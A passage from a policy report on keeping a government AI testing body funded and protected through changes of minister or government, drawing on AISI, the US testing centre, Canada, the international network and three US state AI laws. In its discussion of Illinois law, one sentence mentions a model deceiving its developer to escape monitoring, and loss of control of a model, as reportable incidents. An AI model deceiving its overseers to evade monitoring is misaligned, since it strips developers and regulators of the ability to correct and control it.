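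Funding announcements are fragile when they cover a longer period than the budget. In 2023 the Conservative government promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for AI computing. Labour shelved both in August 2024, a month after taking office, saying that its predecessor had not set the money aside. It revived the supercomputer in June 2025 with £750 million. The ten-month delay is about as much time as the example programme would lose from one bad change of government.

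The national quantum programme shows that long-term funding can work without a special law. In 2013 George Osborne, then chancellor, announced £270 million over five years for quantum sensors, computers and communications, and the programme has continued under every government since. The money came in phases of about five years, mostly as grants to groups of universities working with companies. A minister who lost interest mid-phase would have had to cancel contracts that were already running.

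The programme's ten-year promises were less secure than its five-year grants. In 2023 Sunak's government promised £2.5 billion over ten years. Labour funded a new set of research centres within weeks of winning power, but in April 2025 it announced only one year's funding, £121 million. Two months later it promised £670 million for quantum computing and a ten-year settlement for the national computing centre. A body that tests AI and publishes the faults in companies' products needs more secure funding than a quantum laboratory does, because its work provokes opposition that quantum research does not.

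Fees from companies are one alternative to the annual budget. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992, and fees now supply nearly half of its income. If the example programme cost £50 million a year, rather less than AISI costs, a levy of £10 million each on five large developers would cover it, a trivial sum for companies of that size.

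The levy would have to be compulsory. If companies paid voluntarily, one that fell out with the programme could withdraw both its model and a fifth of the budget. Even compulsory fees create some dependence, because a regulator funded by fees has reason to please the companies that pay them. Parliament can reduce that risk by setting the total in advance and giving companies no say in how the programme spends it.

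An endowment, a lump sum that the body invests and spends from, offers the most independence. The amount that the example programme would need for ten years is

£50 million × (1 − 1.03^(−10)) / 0.03 = £427 million,

if the fund earned 3% a year above inflation. To run for ever on the same terms it would need £1.67 billion.

Britain has done this at least once, when it created Nesta, an innovation body, in 1998 with £250 million from the National Lottery. After reviewing public bodies in 2010, the coalition government decided that Nesta should leave the public sector. Nesta became a charity in 2012, kept its endowment and is still operating. A testing body could survive in the same way, but as a charity it would be asking for access to models without government backing. The Treasury is also unlikely to favour handing over £427 million when nobody knows what testing will cost in five years.

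### The case against protection

Critics of legal protection can argue that it weakens accountability to voters, that it can make a mistaken policy hard to change, and that AI changes too fast for any law to keep up.

The accountability argument against protecting a programme is that it constrains people whom voters chose later. The majority that passes an Act has no better claim to govern than the majority that wants to repeal it, yet repeal takes time and effort while doing nothing takes neither. In Britain this objection is weaker than it sounds, because a simple majority can repeal almost anything. A minister loses only the ability to close the programme quickly or quietly. But parliamentary time is scarce, and a useless body may survive for years because no minister thinks abolishing it is worth a bill.

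Protection can also reduce scrutiny. Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act on the grounds that a small agency should not spend its time answering requests. The example programme should not copy this, since the main argument for protecting it is that the public can see its findings.

The argument about mistakes is more serious. Governments know least about a policy when they start it, which is also when they write its protections. Suppose the programme is worth £100 million a year if the policy is right and nothing if it is wrong, and costs £50 million a year either way. Without protection, a good programme has about a 40% chance of closing within ten years, based on the earlier estimate for executive bodies. If it closes halfway through on average, the expected net loss is £100 million. Suppose also that ministers would spot a bad programme and close it after three years.

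Protecting the policy completely for ten years would save the £100 million if the policy is right and waste £350 million, the cost of seven more years, if it is wrong. That is worthwhile only if the chance that the policy is wrong is below 22%. Protecting it for five years, followed by a review that reaches the right answer, would save the same amount if the policy is right and waste only £100 million if it is wrong. That is worthwhile as long as the policy is more likely to be right than wrong.

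Both results assume that ministers close an unprotected programme when it deserves to close, which is generous to ministers. James and colleagues' evidence on missed targets suggests otherwise. If ministers close programmes for other reasons, their freedom to do so does little to correct mistakes, and the case for protection is stronger. But reviews can also go wrong, especially if the body chooses its own reviewer.

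Good evidence supports the argument from speed. Emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would start almost at once, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it would grow about twelvefold over those 18 months. Any test named in the Act would be far too easy by the time anyone had to apply it.

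The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a related difficulty. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Legislators chose training compute as a convenient stand-in for ability, but developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, such as letting them reason for longer when they answer. The drafters expected such changes and allowed the European Commission to change the threshold without a new law.

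### Fixing the duty and leaving the method open

The Climate Change Act and the European threshold suggest that, to deal with the problem of speed, the legislature should set what the programme must achieve and let somebody closer to the work decide how. The SAFE AI Act would take this approach with its most ambitious power, which would let the testing centre make companies keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. The law itself would not set those limits.

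An Act for the example programme might divide things as follows.

| Subject | Fixed in the Act | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test the most capable models for dangerous abilities | Which abilities, tests and tools |
| Coverage | Companies above a threshold must give access before release | The threshold, which ministers update by regulations |
| Publication | An annual report to Parliament; results public unless a stated security reason applies | Format and timing |
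| Leadership | Five-year term; written reasons to Parliament for early removal | Who holds the post |
| Review | An independent review in year five | How the reviewers judge the programme |
| Ending | Parliament must vote | Whether the work moves elsewhere |

The fourth and third rows would have applied to the American centre's troubles. The White House could still have removed a director after four days, but it would have had to say why. Congress would have known that a report existed, even if the centre withheld dangerous details.

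A review date can do harm if the law ends automatically unless the legislature renews it. Under such a sunset clause, neglect is enough to close a programme, which is a particular risk when ministers keep changing. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber attacks expired at the end of September 2025, during a dispute over government funding. Although it had supporters in both parties, it was out of force for about six weeks until Congress revived it. Congress has always renewed the drug fees, as it must every five years, but the drug industry wants them to continue because they speed up approvals. The AI industry may not feel the same way about testing.

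The example programme should therefore continue by default. After the review, the minister should have to recommend to Parliament, within a set time, say six months, whether to continue, change or end the programme. A new minister would then have to read the evidence before deciding.

A programme can also gain some protection without an Act. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should work with ARIA to develop a research agenda on subjects such as verifying what AI companies are doing. If ARIA paid for part of that research, the grants would come from a body that no minister can dissolve alone before 2032, although ARIA could still drop the subject.

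### Laws that did not hold

Several British laws meant to bind later governments have failed. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 was meant to stop prime ministers from calling elections when it suited them, and required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an early one. In October 2019 Boris Johnson failed to get that majority. Parliament then took three days to pass a new Act, by ordinary majority, that set an election date. It repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

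The Child Poverty Act 2010 set targets for 2020, but Parliament removed them in 2016. The International Development Act of 2015 set a target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. The government cut aid to 0.5% from 2021 without repealing the Act, which required only that a minister explain the shortfall to Parliament. In 2025 Starmer announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027.

A government can also remove protection from many bodies at once. After the coalition's review, the Public Bodies Act 2011 gave ministers power to abolish or merge a long list of statutory bodies by order. Each of those bodies had its own Act, but the 2011 Act greatly weakened the protection this gave.

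The aid target offers the clearest lesson for a testing programme. If an Act requires ministers to fund testing but only makes them explain when they don't, they will comply only as long as they find the explanation embarrassing. A duty that someone can enforce in court, as campaigners did with the carbon budgets, is stronger. Duties on companies may be stronger still, because a regulator can fine a company, and other companies that have already complied will complain if the rules are removed.

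Even those duties can be postponed before they take effect. The European AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act came into force, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Colorado had already moved the start of its AI law from February to June 2026. The European rules for general-purpose models had a shorter lead time and began to apply on schedule in August 2025.

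A long delay before a law takes effect also makes it more likely that the people responsible for it will leave first. If ministers stay two years on average, a minister has a 53% chance of leaving within 18 months, the waiting period in the SAFE AI Act. The sponsors could reduce this risk by starting the simplest duty, access for government testers, within a few months and letting the duties that depend on new standards follow later.

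## Building support outside the minister's office

A majority in Parliament can repeal any law that protects a testing programme, so the law lasts only while repeal would be politically difficult. Most of the people who could make it difficult work outside the minister's office.

### Legislators and committees

Support from several parties makes an election less likely to end a programme, because the winning party already has members who backed it. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed its law on advanced AI almost unanimously, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Senate Republicans, who were in the minority, then published their own summary of the law, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and politicians find it awkward to campaign against a law they have publicised.

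Agreeing in principle is easy, however, and support for a budget is a better test of commitment. The bill to put the American testing centre into law won a unanimous committee vote, but its sponsor withdrew his request for a much larger budget. Parties can also change their minds, as British Conservatives did about the Climate Change Act.

Parliamentary committees often provide more continuity than ministers. MPs elect the chairs of Commons select committees, who normally serve until the next election. Byrne has chaired the business committee since September 2024 and has outlasted two of the cabinet ministers responsible for AISI. A committee can question ministers in public and publish a report, and by convention the government replies within two months. It cannot stop the government from closing a body such as AISI, and ministers can be slow to cooperate.

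In Washington, a committee's strength depends on who has the majority. The White House could ignore Khanna's letter about the American centre because his party was in the minority. From January, Democrats will chair the House committees and be able to issue subpoenas.

A British programme head is a civil servant, so they cannot campaign for the programme and they give evidence to committees on behalf of ministers. They can still publish results that MPs find useful and answer MPs' questions promptly, which over several years probably achieves more than lobbying would.

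### Security agencies

Ministers rarely like to overrule security agencies, so a programme gains a valuable ally when one of these agencies relies on its tests. AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on plans for incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It also has a link to foreign intelligence services. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share sensitive reports on AI through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

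Support from security agencies fails when they take over the testing, as some American officials thought had happened when the White House brought in the National Security Agency in June 2026. Security agencies also prefer secrecy. A programme that publishes little keeps their trust but gives MPs, researchers and the public less reason to defend it. The agencies care mostly about weapons and cyber attacks, so a programme that relies on them will find it harder to keep testing for anything else.

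### Researchers and firms that use the tests

Researchers with grants will protest if a programme closes, though ministers can dismiss the protest as self-interest. Companies that check AI systems for other businesses could be stronger allies. In Britain these companies and related organisations account for 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They propose that AISI help set the standard for firms that test AI used in essential services, and that Britain's accreditation service certify the firms that meet it. Those firms would have a commercial reason to want AISI to stay open and keep the standard up to date.

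At present they have less reason to support the institute, because the openness of Inspect, AISI's testing software, protects the software but makes the institute easier to do without. AISI could set standards only if a minister decided to widen its job, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff. Firms that profit when their clients pass would also want easy tests.

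### The international network

In November 2024, testing bodies from ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

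| Date | What members did | Who led | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot test of one model | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Not listed |
| 2025 | Tested AI agents | Singapore, Britain | Not listed |
| December 2025 | Met in San Diego and changed the network's name | Britain became coordinator | Host |
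| July 2026 | Met in Seoul and completed first guidance on good practice | Britain, as coordinator | Member |

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describe the first two tests. The second test came out three weeks after Trump took office, but members must have planned it while Biden was president, so the change of government may not explain why the United States was absent.

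The third test shows how much members rely on one another. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on whether agents leak private information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six members translated the material and marked the results in their own languages. Britain led the part on hacking and ran the same two sets of tests as Australia and the EU's AI Office, each with different settings.

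The group needed people who could read the languages, because the AI models it tried as judges disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually too lenient. If Kenya's government had withdrawn halfway through, the rest of the group would have lost their Kiswahili markers and complained, but they would have kept the tasks Kenya had already written.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a response to the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" probably also made membership easier for the Trump administration to defend. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credited the American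 centre with founding the network and promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in it. The centre did so under Biden, when it had a different name, but claiming credit for the network gives the Trump administration a reason to keep it.

Six of the group's nine member countries have changed their president or prime minister since the launch: the United States, Canada, South Korea, Japan, France and Britain. All ten members were still listed as members in July 2026, when they finished their first guidance for outside testers. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on a question the group had left open.

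Continued membership is weak evidence of commitment, because staying in requires very little. The American centre missed two joint tests and kept its seat. The network also does not bind its members outside its own meetings. AISI was coordinating the network in September 2026 when the White House held up AISI's access to new American models.

### Canada under a new minister

Canada is a useful third case because its new AI minister began as something of a sceptic. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 (The Logic, 2024), having budgeted C$50 million for it over five years. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and in May appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist new to parliament, to the new post of AI minister. In his first speech, Solomon said that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and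 regulation" (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*).

The Trudeau government's bill to regulate AI had already failed to become law. The new government would not say whether it would bring the bill back, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. The institute still announced new research grants, with a supportive statement from Solomon, and in July it joined a British-led project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its grant programme awarded C$2.4 million during 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

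Solomon's emphasis then shifted. The national AI strategy of June 2026, *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), gave the institute another C$50 million to track new risks and evaluate models. By September he was discussing an international AI safety organisation with other G7 ministers, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026).

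The bill lapsed because it needed a new decision, but the institute could continue without one because it already had five years of funding. The institute's structure may also have helped. Solomon's department leads it, but the National Research Council does some of the research and CIFAR, a research charity, awards the grants, so closing it would have meant undoing arrangements with both. British partners also gave the new minister something to announce within weeks of taking office.

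Canada is a mild test, since the same party stayed in power and Solomon has held the post throughout. But the institute's survival through the first year mattered, because the government then had an institute to expand when its interest in safety returned.

In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI testing partnership that began in May 2024, although Britain has since changed prime minister twice and Canada once. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists regular exchanges about new risks and work on common standards. The two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The statement contains no budget or dates, so either government could let the partnership lapse quietly.

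South Korea's parliament gave the country's AI safety institute a legal basis by passing the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the government opened the institute (Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). After Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, parliament amended the Act, partly to reorganise the presidential AI committee (MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). The institute's international work continued, and the network met in Seoul the following summer.

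### State laws as a second line of defence

If a national testing body weakens, other jurisdictions may still have rules that the same companies must obey. Three American states have passed similar laws regulating the largest AI developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
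| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's dates and deadlines are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and IAPP's *The new frontier*. California's are from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

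If the American centre closed, these laws would still require companies to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to officials who do not work for the president. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers use the same models everywhere. British testers can also read the companies' published frameworks.

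But under these laws, no state tests models itself or can demand a test before release. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own policies, so a company with weak policies could pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* counts the theft of a model, or loss of control of one, as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring can count without an injury, but many other near misses would not. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. State officials may pass them to the federal government but do not have to.

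The laws also share a weakness, because Congress could override all of them at once. If each had a 20% chance of repeal within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three would be under 1%. If there were also a 30% chance that Congress overrode them together, the chance of losing all three would rise to about 31%. These percentages are invented, but in June 2026 a House draft from members of both parties did propose overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would do the same and also give the government power to stop dangerous releases.

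Such a bargain could be good if the federal power lasted, but a new president could leave it unused, and the state laws would no longer be there to fall back on. Illinois has a better arrangement, which keeps the state duty in law but lets officials accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules as compliance with the state's own (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

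Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it had taken any state to court. States have turnover too. California will get a new governor in January 2027, who could enforce SB 53 less vigorously without any change to the law.

### When support becomes dependence

If a programme cannot do without an ally, that ally can gain control over it. This risk is greatest with the companies whose models the programme tests. Narayan told Parliament in October that government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own systems, yet AISI's access to those systems still depended on his talks with the developers.

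Even without threats from a company, testers who expect to ask for access to its next model in four months may soften a finding or let the company choose which results to publish. Some may also hope to work there. Outsiders would see none of this, so good relations with companies could reflect either trust or timidity.

Voluntary access is also likely to fail at some point. If the example programme tests models from five companies, and each has a 10% chance of withholding a model in any year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so that year. The head should therefore treat a refusal as an ordinary event and agree the terms beforehand. The programme, not the company, should decide what to publish, after giving the company a set period to fix any weakness. It should also publish a yearly list of the major models it could not test before release. Press reports, not an official list,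 revealed that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1.

Some companies may refuse such terms. The programme can still test open-weight models without permission and closed models once they are on sale. These tests come late, but they give the testers enough work to stay in practice and make it easier for the programme to turn down bad terms.

### Early signs that support is fading

Support usually weakens before anyone announces a closure. In the figures below, the example programme is assumed to publish one report a month on average, have 33 departures a year and need four months to fill each post.

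| Sign | Normal | Worth questioning | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed publications | A month with no report | Three months with none | The American centre, from June 2026 |
| Unfilled posts | About 11 vacancies | 20 vacancies, or an acting head for four months | The American centre had no permanent director 16 weeks after Fall resigned |
| Shorter funding | Three-year budgets | A single year's money | Britain's quantum programme, April 2025 |
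| Narrower remit | A change that the minister explains | A subject that disappears without explanation | American reports on Chinese models, which stopped covering propaganda |
| Less contact abroad | Junior staff at some meetings | No part in joint tests | The United States in the network, 2025 |

If reports appear at random, at an average of one a month, the chance of a month without one is 37%, but the chance of three such months in a row is only 5%.

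Shorter funding periods give warning, but they also do harm because the programme has to get through more renewals. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing, a programme with three-year budgets has an 86% chance of getting through all three of its renewals in ten years. With annual budgets it faces nine renewals, and the chance falls to 63%.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these signs predict closure, and some would have been false alarms. The quantum programme got a one-year budget, then a larger settlement two months later. AISI lost part of its remit in 2025 but kept growing in importance. Several signs together are more worrying, as happened at the American centre in the second half of 2026.

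One sign is a reason to ask the department what happened, and two within six months are a reason for an MP to submit a written question, which ministers normally answer within days or weeks. The question is easier to ask if the programme already publishes its vacancies, how long its budget runs and the number of reports it has issued, because anyone can then compare this year with last.
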